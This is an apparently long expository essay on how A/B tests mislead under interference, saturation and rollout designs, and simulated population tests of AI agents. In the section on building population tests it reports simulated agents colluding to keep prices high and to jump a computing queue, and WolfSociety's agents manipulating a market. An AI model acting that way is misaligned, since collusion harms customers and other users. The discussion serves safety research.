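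*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes how companies running A/B tests often train their models on pooled data from both groups. Suppose a new version of a recommender shows people more unfamiliar videos. Its users watch 1 percent less as a result, but their viewing helps the system identify good videos to recommend to everyone. If all users had the new version, these recommendations would raise viewing by 5 percent. In a test on 5 percent of users, they raise viewing by about 0.25 percent in both groups, so the new version appears to reduce viewing by 1 percent. The company therefore rejects it, although deploying it to everyone would have raised viewing by 4 percent overall.

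The error reverses if the old version does the exploring and the new one doesn't. Viewing then rises by 1 percent among the new version's users, who still benefit from the old version's discoveries. After a full launch those discoveries stop, and viewing falls by 4 percent.

Competition matters most when a company tests a ranking formula on some creators' videos. In a hypothetical example, viewers have time for 100 views, and half of the videos use a new formula. The formula gives those videos higher scores, so they get 56 of the views, but each view produces 0.95 units of engagement instead of 1. The new formula's videos collect 53.2 units, against 44 for the others, an apparent gain of 21 percent. If all videos used the formula, there would still be only 100 views, and total engagement would fall by 5 percent.

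A good formula can fail the same test if it gives its videos lower scores. If those videos get only 44 views but each view is worth 10 percent more, they collect 48.4 units against 56. That looks like a 14 percent loss, though a full launch would bring a 10 percent gain.

The supply of items changes more slowly. Suppose a new design makes people watch captioned videos 10 percent longer, but only 5 percent of videos have captions. A test finds a 0.5 percent gain in viewing. If creators respond to the launch by captioning 60 percent of videos, the gain becomes 6 percent. A system that ranks by clicks could instead raise viewing by 2 percent in a test, then cause a net loss of 3 percent once creators start writing misleading titles that cut viewing by 5 percent.

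In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the online games platform Roblox, report a case much like the captions. A redesigned thumbnail had no significant effect in tests before each of two launches, but analyses after both launches found gains, perhaps because creators had updated their images. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of these gains, and a few selected examples don't show how common the problem is.

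### Bias measured on real platforms

The clearest measurement comes from Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service. Zhan, Han and colleagues (*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, 2024) split its viewers and creators into three separate markets for eight days, with about a million videos in total. One market used the new algorithm for promoted videos, one used the old algorithm, and the third ran an ordinary test with half of the creators assigned to each. Comparing the first two markets gave a benchmark without competition between the algorithms.

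The ordinary test was misleading on two of the three measures of engagement. On one, it showed a statistically significant gain where the benchmark showed a significant loss. On another, it showed a gain where the benchmark showed no clear effect. Both methods showed a gain on the third.

The new algorithm's videos got 56 percent of views in the ordinary test, the figure used in the example above. Comparing engagement per view would remove the bias in that example, but it didn't remove it on Weixin because the two sets of videos reached different viewers. Four characteristics that predict engagement differed by 7 to 9 percent between the audiences. The benchmark is also limited because each market was a third of the normal size and eight days is too short for creators to change what they make.

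In an Airbnb experiment, competition between listings made higher guest fees appear to reduce bookings more than they did. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes a test that charged higher fees on some listings than on others. Guests could avoid the higher fee by booking a similar place without it, which they couldn't do if every listing charged more. A comparison with a test that assigned fees to whole clusters of listings suggested that this interference accounted for at least 32.6 percent of the first test's estimated effect. A second pricing experiment pointed in the same direction, but its result was not statistically significant.

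Bias from shared training data is harder to measure. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls it symbiosis bias, because each algorithm learns from data the other produced. In the worst cases of the paper's simulation, an ordinary test overstated how often people would accept an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. The bias usually shrank as the treated share grew, probably because the algorithm could rely less on its competitor's exploration.

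Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large recommender system that boosted recently published items in some countries, with a treated share of 25 percent. Viewers in countries without the boost also watched recently published items more if their tastes overlapped with those of viewers in treated countries. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This pattern is what we would expect if the boost's effect leaked through shared training data, but similar countries might also have changed for other reasons, and Brennan and colleagues say their evidence is not fully rigorous.

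Leaks also occur when treated users share videos with people in the control group, as happens on Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) explains that this sharing makes the two groups more alike, so an ordinary test underestimates the treatment's effect.

A very small test largely avoids such leaks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that treated 10 percent of users and changed about 0.25 percent of their daily recommendations. If treated users are typical, that is one in 4,000 recommendations across the platform, too few to affect the control group much. But a change this small also gives the system very little chance to learn from it and creators very little chance to respond, so the test reveals less about the effects of a full launch.

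### How much recommendations change what people choose

All these loops are weaker if people would have made the same choices anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat. Counting such clicks produced earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30 percent of activity on shopping sites. Many of those customers might have searched for a hat themselves, so the true effect could be much smaller.

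*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate people's tastes from the algorithm's influence. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of whom had watched far-right news. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, to give YouTube the same evidence of taste for each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations, each by a different rule: the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion or a random homepage suggestion.

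On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material and small for centrists. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

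This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm was pushing typical users towards extremes in 2021 and 2022, but it doesn't settle how the platform as a whole affects politics. The experiment consisted of about 1,300 automated viewing runs, including repeats, while more than two billion people used YouTube as usual, so it is itself a low-share measurement. It can't show whether recommendations affect which videos creators make. Earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped the real users' tastes.

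Other field evidence is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and a study in which following chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. Jiang and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw. Small effects on individuals can still have large effects on which items succeed, because a slight push in the same direction across millions of people can decide which of two similar songs becomes a hit.

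### Safety harms and losses of variety

Most of this research measures clicks, viewing time, bookings or variety. If recommendations for coffee crowd out those for electrical outlets, customers have less choice and some sellers lose income, but calling that a safety failure would be an exaggeration. The feedback loop becomes a safety problem when it amplifies something that can seriously hurt people. A lending model that causes some of the defaults it predicts can do this, and so could a feed that responds to a teenager's interest in dieting with increasingly extreme advice.

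The platform experiments didn't measure such harms, but the same biases could affect a safety test. Suppose a company gives half of its users a new filter for videos of dangerous stunts. Before the test, each group saw 100 of these videos an hour. During the test, the treated group sees 60, and the control group sees 90 because both groups share a model that learns from the filter. Comparing the two groups gives a reduction of a third, although the treated group's exposure fell by 40 percent.

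Competition could make the same filter look better than it is. If creators have paid for a fixed number of views, the system may show the blocked videos to the control group instead. If the control group then saw 110 of them and the treated group saw 60, the measured reduction would be 45 percent. Part of that apparent reduction would come from exposing the control group to more danger.

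## Field experiments that vary how many people are exposed

Testing a filter on half of a platform's users shows what happens when half of them have it. To learn about other shares, experimenters can give the filter to a different share of people in each of several groups. They need many groups that barely affect each other, such as towns, schools or local job markets.

### Saturation designs

In a saturation design, experimenters randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and then randomly choose which people in the group to treat. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analysed what these experiments can measure and how precisely. Assigning the shares at random matters because the places that adopt a technology fastest usually differ in other ways. For example, robotaxi companies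 may prefer cities with wide, simple streets, which would have fewer crashes anyway.

Suppose a regulator could do this with automated cars in 50 isolated towns, with ten towns at each share. Each town has 1,000 cars and follows the earlier invented example, in which human drivers get impatient and automated cars get in each other's way. The table shows the average number of crashes per year.

| Automated share | Per 1,000 automated cars | Per 1,000 human-driven cars | Whole town |
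|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 45 | 108 | 92 |
| 50% | 70 | 115 | 93 |
| 75% | 95 | 123 | 102 |
| 100% | 120 | – | 120 |

Towns with no automated cars have 100 crashes per 1,000 cars. In towns where 25 percent of cars are automated, those cars have 63 fewer crashes per 1,000 than human-driven cars in the same town. Part of that gap arises because human drivers there have 8 more crashes per 1,000 than drivers in towns with no automated cars. Compared with cars in those towns, automated cars have 55 fewer crashes per 1,000, and the town as a whole has 8 fewer.

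At 50 percent, the automated cars' advantage over human-driven cars in the same town shrinks to 45, and 15 of that comes from the human-driven cars crashing more. The town's total crashes have hardly changed. At 75 percent, automated cars are still safer than the town's human-driven cars, and even slightly safer than cars in the untouched towns, yet the town has more crashes than it would with no automation. At 100 percent, the town has no human drivers left to compare with, so the increase of 20 crashes can be seen only by comparing it with the untouched towns.

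The change for a whole group at share p is

p[Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)] + (1 − p)[Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)]

Here Y(1, p) is the average outcome of treated units in groups with share p, Y(0, p) is the average for untreated units in those groups, and Y(0, 0) is the average in groups with no treatment. The first bracket is the treated units' gain or loss compared with groups with no treatment, and the second is the spillover on their untreated neighbours. When p is 1, the formula gives the global effect.

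Baird and colleagues call a treatment diversionary when the treated people's gains come partly at the expense of untreated people in the same group. In an extreme case, a job-training course creates no jobs, so its graduates do better than their neighbours whatever share of people take it, but total employment never changes. For intestinal worms, comparing treated and untreated people can instead understate the benefit of treatment. Where worms are common, treated people soon catch them again from others, so they are little better off than their untreated neighbours. The medicine would look useless in a comparison within one village, even though treating nearly everybody works.

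These experiments need many groups. Suppose the outcomes of any two cars in a town have a correlation of 0.05 because they share the same streets and weather. In a comparison between towns, 1,000 cars in one town then provide about as much information as 20 unrelated cars, by the formula for the effective number of independent systems. Adding towns therefore helps much more than adding cars to each town. Baird and colleagues also show that varying the share of people treated across groups makes the simple comparison between treated people and groups with no treatment less precise.

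Comparing groups with two different treated shares can show how effects on both treated and untreated people change as the share rises. The best pair is calculated to be about 15 and 85 percent if outcomes within a group are uncorrelated, and even further apart if they are correlated. An AI company that compares a 1 percent pilot with a 5 percent pilot is therefore using shares much too close together to learn about interaction effects.

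### Job placement in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used a saturation design to study a program to help unemployed graduates in France. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible job seekers to be offered the program: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. Eligible job seekers were under 30, had at least a two-year degree, and had typically been out of work for six months or more.

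The program paid private agencies to give each person a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency received 25 percent of its fee when a person enrolled, 40 percent when that person found a job lasting at least six months, and the remaining 35 percent if they were still working six months later.

The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas without an offer. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than similar people in areas with no program. Compared with people in the program-free areas, those offered help were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers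 running an ordinary trial, without the program-free areas, would have reported the 2.5-point difference as a success.

The loss to untreated people is less certain than the gain, since it was significant only at the 10 percent level. It was larger where jobs were scarce. According to J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, untreated people in the most competitive job markets were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in comparable areas where no one was treated. This fits the study's theory that when employers have few vacancies, better job hunting mostly changes who gets them. The loss was also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

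Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found long-term jobs because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 other eligible people in the same areas missed out on one. They caution against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, because the plausible range includes zero. The gains to treated people had also disappeared after 12 months, so at best the program helped some people find work a little sooner.

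The trial could not detect any increase in the harm as the treated share rose from 25 to 75 percent. One likely reason is that the shares applied only to eligible people, who made up about 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so that increase raised the treated fraction of all young job seekers by less than 10 points. Only about 43 percent of the jobless people offered the program enrolled, so even a "100 percent" area had roughly 8 percent of its young job seekers in it.

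A trial of AI agents could easily have the same problem. If a company offered shopping agents to all of its customers in a city, but only a fifth of the city's shoppers were customers and half of those customers accepted, the agents would handle at most about a tenth of the city's shopping. That is far from saturation, even though every customer was offered an agent.

### Petrol prices in Germany

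Sometimes adoption varies enough to study its effects without an experiment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. It found that the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

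The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from prices. In a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that the researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two of these habits came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to promote the software.

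Station owners might have bought the software because they already expected higher margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters is less likely to respond to conditions at one station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent when all the stations had adopted the software, compared with similar markets where none had.

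If a station's margin is 10 cents on a €1.50 litre, a 40 percent rise in that margin adds 4 cents to the price, or less than 3 percent. The higher price is a cost to customers and not a safety failure, but it's one of the clearest real examples of an interaction effect that a trial at a single firm would miss. If stations had adopted the software independently, a 20 percent share would have put it at both stations in only 4 percent of two-station markets, and at just one of the two in 32 percent.

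The stations' responses to each other suggest why both had to adopt. Once every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to react to a price rise. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its competitor matches the cut, so if that happens within minutes, there is hardly any reason to cut. If only one station reacts quickly, it can still profit by undercutting the slower one.

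This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some stations may have changed their habits for other reasons, and a brand's adoption could coincide with other changes in its strategy. Clark and Ershov also point out that nobody could observe whether competing stations had bought the same software. This matters a lot to a regulator, because requiring different suppliers might prevent the rise if it depends on sharing one, but would do nothing if any two fast algorithms produce it.

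In other markets, prices may rise without full adoption. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study in which prices rose for all sellers even though only some had adopted faster pricing technology. People can also weaken the effect by choosing not to use the algorithms. In the laboratory experiments of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could decide whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did at first, but fewer did as they gained experience, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion.

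### Treating a whole market at once

A cluster trial treats everybody in some groups and nobody in the others. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) describes it as a special case of a saturation design. If the groups don't affect one another, a cluster trial measures the global effect directly, without using any groups to test intermediate shares.

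Intermediate shares can matter too. In the invented town described earlier, where automated cars confuse people at first, a cluster trial would measure the fall in crashes from 100 to 20 but not the rise to 110 at a 25 percent share. A city that adopted the cars gradually would still go through that rise, and it might abandon them before crashes fell.

When there is only one market, experimenters can switch the treatment on and off for the whole market over time. A robotaxi company might use a new dispatching system across a city in randomly chosen weeks and the old one in the rest. Because only one system runs at a time, the two never compete for the same passengers. But effects from one period can carry over into the next.

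Suppose delays move halfway to their new level each day after a switch. If the company alternates the systems daily, the measured difference is only a third of the true one, because delays don't have time to adjust fully before the next switch. Alternating weekly raises the measured difference to 72 percent of the true one, and also ignoring the first three days of each week raises it to 94 percent. *Higher-Order Causal Message Passing for Experimentation with Complex Interference* (2024) cites research on combining switching with clusters, which helps when effects spread across both space and time.

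Switching works best for effects that appear and fade quickly, such as queues and prices, and works badly for habits. Pedestrians who have learned over a year that automated cars always stop won't forget it during a week without them, and video creators won't rewrite their titles each time the experiment switches.

### Projecting from a partial rollout

Companies often increase the treated share in stages already. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) describes a possible schedule at LinkedIn that treats 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 percent of users over five days. The paper shows how to fit a curve through the average outcomes at each stage and extend it to 100 percent. Experimenters don't need to know who affects whom, as long as they choose the treated people at random and the curve is simple enough.

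The curve is simpler when fewer units interact at once. If each person's treatment affects others separately, the average outcome follows a straight line. If pairs matter, as in the formula for encounters between two cars, the curve is a quadratic, and three measurements determine it. If harm also depends on particular combinations of three, as in a standoff where two robotaxis block a third, the curve is a cubic and takes four measurements to determine.

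Crashes in the 50 invented towns follow a quadratic exactly. A regulator who measured them without error at shares of 0, 2.5 and 5 percent could therefore calculate the number at 100 percent:

741 × (crashes at 0%) − 1,520 × (crashes at 2.5%) + 780 × (crashes at 5%)

The true averages are 100, 98.79375 and 97.675, and the formula correctly gives 120 crashes. Rounding the last two to 98.79 and 97.68 would raise the answer to about 130, because the weights are very large. If the middle count were one crash too high, the projection would be minus 1,400.

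If the three measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, the projection's typical error is √(741² + 1,520² + 780²), or about 1,900, times that size. With measurements at 0, 25 and 50 percent, the weights are 3, −8 and 6, and the multiplier is only about 10. The table shows this multiplier for evenly spaced shares starting at 0, using the fewest measurements that each curve needs.

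| Largest share measured | Straight line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 1,900 | 149,000 |
| 20% | 6 | 99 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 62 |

Suppose a town's yearly crash total typically varies by 10. If an experiment tests deployment shares only up to 5 percent, projecting the total at saturation to within about 10 crashes would take 3.5 million town-years of data at each share. With shares up to 50 percent, it would take about 110 town-years at each share, or 11 years in each of ten towns. Observing a fully automated town directly would take about one year.

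Assuming a simpler curve reduces the random error but can introduce a larger mistake. A straight line through the true values at 0 and 5 percent predicts about 54 crashes at saturation instead of 120. Cortez and colleagues recommend a fairly simple curve when the true shape is unknown, because complicated curves become so unstable outside the measured range. That is sensible statistical advice, but in a safety decision it could lead people to accept a precise but wrong answer instead of admitting that the data can't settle the question.

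Changes over time can also distort the projection, because each stage happens on a different date. In the invented town, if better weather reduced crashes by one at each stage, the projection from shares up to 5 percent would be 40 crashes too low. Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for such trends using people the treatment has not affected at any stage, but a town where every driver regularly meets automated cars may have no such people.

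They tested the method on simulated networks, with no measurement noise and with outcomes that followed the assumed kind of curve. Its estimates were correct on average, while those of the simpler methods they compared it with were biased. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but not that real outcomes follow such simple curves.

The method fails when there is a threshold above the highest share tested. In the invented town described earlier, where crashes jump above a 60 percent share, perfect measurements at 0, 25 and 50 percent would give 100, 80 and 60 crashes, which lie on a straight line. Extending that line to saturation would predict 20 crashes, but the true number is 150. More data at the same shares would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. Engineers might still predict the threshold from its mechanism, for example by calculating the share at which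 requests would exceed what the remote staff can answer.

Concentrating the treatment in a few places reduces how far experimenters must extrapolate to saturation. If a country has 20 equal towns and can automate only 5 percent of its cars, it could automate 5 percent in every town, or half of the cars in two of them. The second plan uses the same number of automated cars but tests a share much closer to saturation, although two towns may not be typical. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) similarly combines staged rollouts with groups, and shows that knowing something about who affects whom can improve the estimate by helping experimenters choose better groups.

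### Which AI systems could have such a trial

Trials like these are most feasible where an AI system's effects stay in one place. A port or a university campus could allow only automated vehicles. A company with many separate offices could give AI agents to no staff in some offices, half the staff in others and all the staff in the rest. A platform can divide its users and creators into separate markets, as Weixin Channels did.

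Varying exposure is harder in cities, because a robotaxi company can saturate its own taxi service in a small city but can't make residents give up their cars. To reach half of all traffic, it would need enormous public support or a purpose-built city. The French researchers could treat their areas as fairly separate partly because only 17 percent of the eligible young people who found work had moved to get it. Many networks have no such natural divisions. Cortez and colleagues note that splitting a well-connected network into groups inevitably leaves many connections between the groups, which biases the results.

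Separate cities may also share a model, remote staff or servers. If a robotaxi company trains one model on data from every city, data from the treated cities also changes the driving in untreated ones. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to give each city its own model, training data and staff, but the trial would then no longer represent how the company normally operates.

Researchers also learn less about rare failures from studying many groups when those groups share software. Baird and colleagues' calculations assume that outcomes in different groups are uncorrelated, but a bad update could affect every group at once. Ten saturated cities running the same software might give ten useful measurements of ordinary congestion but only one test of whether a bad update will stop every car, so a year without such an update would be no more reassuring in ten cities than in one.

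Global financial markets are probably the hardest setting for this kind of experiment. A regulator could ban AI trading in some randomly chosen shares and allow it in others, but the programs would move their money to the permitted shares, and a general rush to sell would affect both groups. There is no second world market to use for comparison. An AI system whose advice or writing spreads across the whole internet likewise leaves no unexposed group.

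### The ethics of saturating one place

Deliberately saturating a town puts its residents at risk for the benefit of everyone else. Patients can refuse to join an ordinary drug trial, but a pedestrian who refuses to ride in a robotaxi still can't easily avoid a street full of them. The French trial had a milder version of this problem. Job seekers could decline the caseworker, but no job seeker could avoid competing with the people who accepted.

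The best argument for such trials is that the technology would often saturate every town anyway, with no comparison group. In that case, trying it in one place first exposes far fewer people to a hidden danger, and the rest of the country can learn from the result. The argument is much weaker if the technology might not have spread, or if the company could learn the same thing without exposing the public.

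Companies might prefer to run the first trials in poor towns that need the investment and have little power to object. Drawing lots among towns that volunteer seems fairer, and residents could vote on the terms, including compensation and an end date. Towns that volunteer may be unusually keen on the technology, so their results might be too optimistic. That bias seems acceptable, since imposing the trial on an unwilling town would be much worse.

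A trial should also be reversible. The town would need enough buses, human drivers and trained staff to cope if the experimenters switched the system off, and the experimenters should decide in advance what harm would trigger a shutdown. Keeping these reserves costs money, and a real saturated city might not have them, so the trial would be somewhat safer than the future it is meant to represent. Even so, experimenters have no good reason to give real passengers a faulty update or real investors the same misleading advice just to measure the harm. Simulated populations are much better suited to those tests.

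## Testing whole populations of AI agents before release

A population test runs many AI agents together and scores the collective outcome. Testers can try any deployment share from 0 to 100 percent without putting the public at risk. But they have to invent the people, prices and rules that surround the agents, and a mistake in any of these can change the result.

### What tests of single agents miss

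Most tests give one agent a task and check what it does. Suppose a shopping agent always switches to the cheapest reliable seller. A tester who runs it 10,000 times, each time in a separate copy of the market, will find it saves its owner money. But if 10,000 copies of the agent share one market and switch to the same seller at once, the seller runs out of stock. The separate tests couldn't have shown this, because the seller in each test had only one new customer.

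Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted failures among AI agents into three kinds in their 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete can collude. Making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, since the owners may want incompatible things.

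The Australian government commissioned two reports on the same problem from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In the first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." An agent's next decision depends on the messages and events it has already seen, so it may behave differently after several rounds than it did at the start. There are far too many possible histories to test with separate prompts.

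That report covers organisations that control all of their agents. The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also covers agents that belong to different organisations. No single company can test such a system properly, because it can't inspect or run its competitors' agents. The report suggests shared testing environments in which several companies enter their agents. A company without access to one can build plausible stand-ins for its competitors' agents, such as copies of its own, but its guesses about those agents may be wrong.

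Tests of single agents are still worth doing first. They are much cheaper, and an agent that overspends when it shops alone will probably also overspend when it shops alongside many other agents.

### Building a population test

A simulation needs the agents, an environment that responds to what they do, the messaging systems and databases that connect them, and any limits on their actions. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend giving the agents the same model, instructions and tools that they will have in deployment, because small changes can alter the behaviour of the whole group. They also suggest testing whether the result stays the same when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning.

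Testers then choose what the agents will interact with. A new shopping agent could face simulated people, copies of itself, competitors' agents or a few malfunctioning agents. A population of only copies is the simplest to build, but testers can't use it to find out whether another company's agent would exploit the new one.

Testers have to vary deployment share and population size separately. If a test starts with 90 simulated people and 10 agents and then adds another 90 agents, the agents' share rises from 10 to 53 percent and their number rises tenfold. If nobody adds stock to the shops, the stock per buyer also falls by nearly half. If the outcome gets worse, the tester can't tell which of these changes caused it. A better test would replace people with agents while keeping the total at 100, and then enlarge the whole market while keeping the agents' share constant.

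Each condition needs many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If a disaster happens in 1 percent of runs, 20 runs have only an 18 percent chance of including one. Twelve runs without a disaster are still compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent. Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately causing trouble, such as cutting off a database or giving every agent the same false report. These tests show what would happen after such a shock, but not how often to expect one.

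The score should show who is harmed, which the average hid in the two-road experiment, and it should include people who don't use the agents. When pricing agents collude, for example, the company that deploys them profits because its customers pay higher prices, so a company that scored only its own results would count the collusion as a success.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored their simulations with measures they fixed in advance and calculated outside the agents. They repeated each condition and changed only how the agents interacted. Seller agents sometimes drifted into keeping prices high without being told to. In another simulation, two agents repeatedly helped each other to the front of a queue for cheap computing time, leaving others with slow or unaffordable service. Warnings against such behaviour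 often failed when it still benefited the agents. A population test should therefore also try rules that the marketplace enforces, such as a limit on how often anyone can jump the queue.

Querying a language model for every decision is expensive in a large group, so *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had models write their strategies as code before the game began. This also lets developers read the strategies and reject dangerous ones. When successful strategies could spread through the population, larger groups tended to become mostly selfish and worse off. The method suits agents that follow a fixed policy, but it would miss failures that arise when agents revise their strategies during the game.

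### WolfSociety: harmful agents in a simulated market

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of population size so far. It simulates financial societies of 100 to 2,000 agents that send messages over a social network and trade in one market for 30 days. Each ordinary agent has one of five styles, such as cautious investing or following trends. In the main scenario, harmful agents promote an asset to the others and then sell it.

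A society counts as collapsed if, on any one day, harmful messages have spread widely and either the price is badly distorted or trading has become very difficult. The researchers ran each condition 12 times and looked for the harmful fraction at which half the runs collapsed.

The fraction of harmful agents needed to make a society collapse fell from 4.7 percent in societies of 100 agents to 2.2 percent in societies of 2,000, but the number needed rose from about 5 to 44.

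A power law summarises the results across six society sizes. If N is the number of agents, then

harmful fraction at collapse ∝ N<sup>−0.222</sup>

harmful number at collapse ∝ N<sup>0.778</sup>

The second line is the first multiplied by N. Doubling the size of the society lowers the critical fraction by about 14 percent and raises the critical number by about 71 percent. Collapse would always require the same fraction of harmful agents if the exponent in the first line were 0, and the same number if it were −1. The measured exponent is closer to 0, so the fraction is a better guide than the number, but relying on the fraction alone would underestimate the risk in large societies.

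A test with 3 harmful agents among 100 would probably pass. In a society of 2,000, the same 3 percent is 60 harmful agents, more than the 44 needed for an even chance of collapse. The chance of collapse also rises steeply with the harmful fraction. At the four society sizes where this rise could be measured, the chance went from 10 to 90 percent as the harmful fraction increased by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

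A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in larger societies. Below the point of collapse, making the society ten times larger cut the severity score to about an eighth. Severity still fell with society size when the researchers changed how the market's capacity to absorb trades grew with the population. This is consistent with the falling critical fraction, since 5 harmful agents are 5 percent of a society of 100 but only 0.25 percent of a society of 2,000.

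These results are about the share of harmful agents, which is different from deployment share. Every participant is a simulated agent and none replaces a human trader, so the study doesn't show whether a market becomes less safe as ordinary AI traders replace people. It is most relevant to a population of agents in which a few are malicious or compromised.

#### What moved the point of collapse

Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the critical fraction by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over societies of 300 and 1,000 agents. Making agents follow more closely the messages they received barely changed that fraction. When the researchers stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond their first recipients, the chance of collapse never reached 50 percent in the range they tested.

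Hiding the market's reaction from the agents barely changed the critical fraction. The collapse therefore seems to depend mainly on messages spreading, much less on agents reacting to price changes. A trading halt might limit the losses in such a society, but limiting how far messages travel would probably do more to prevent the collapse.

Other kinds of manipulation gave very different results. When harmful agents promoted an asset to an unusually large audience, the transition to collapse came when between 0.3 and 1 percent of agents were harmful. When they placed and cancelled fake orders, it came between 10 and 15 percent. When they traded with themselves to fake a high trading volume, no society collapsed, even with 12 percent harmful agents. Each scenario defines collapse somewhat differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they do not support a universal safe limit.

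#### How few of the agents were language models

Language models controlled at most 5 agents in the societies of 100 and at most 10 in those of 2,000. The rest followed programmed rules. Without any language models, the critical fraction still fell with society size, from 4.75 percent at 100 agents to 3 percent at 1,000.

This makes the scaling pattern more general in one way, since it doesn't depend on a particular model. Zhang and colleagues also found the pattern with five other language models, but this is weak support because the models controlled at most 9 of the 1,000 agents in the larger society. The study is good evidence about how messages spread among rule-following traders in this simulation, but a society run entirely by language models could have a different exponent or follow no simple rule at all.

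### Predicting a population's behaviour from its parts

If testers could predict a group's behaviour by measuring one agent, they would not need to run every population. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to make such predictions with 1,000 agents on simulated social networks. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

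The researchers first questioned single agents. They varied the number of contacts, k, and the number who had shared the post, m, and asked about each combination 200 times. The results gave f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post at that moment. An agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

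1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If the three probabilities for an agent with three contacts were 10, 30 and 50 percent, the agent would have a 68.5 percent chance of sharing a post by the time all three contacts had shared it. The researchers combined these probabilities with the pattern of connections to predict how far each post would spread.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to reach most of the network, though two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The method worked only when the measurement included each agent's number of contacts. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but they shared it 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of their 100 contacts had.

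Ignoring this difference led to large errors. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the average response predicted a large cascade from a tiny number of initial sharers, but the posts needed 4 to 13 percent of agents to share them initially. On a sparse network, the average response did not predict a cascade that reached about 73 percent of agents. Measuring one agent in a single large group generally failed too.

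The simple setup helps explain this success. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements captured everything that could affect their decisions. Shopping agents that remember past purchases and negotiate with sellers would be much harder to predict. Measuring every combination also takes more than two million questions per post, while running one cascade on these networks takes at most a few thousand. The method is therefore most useful for testing many different networks.

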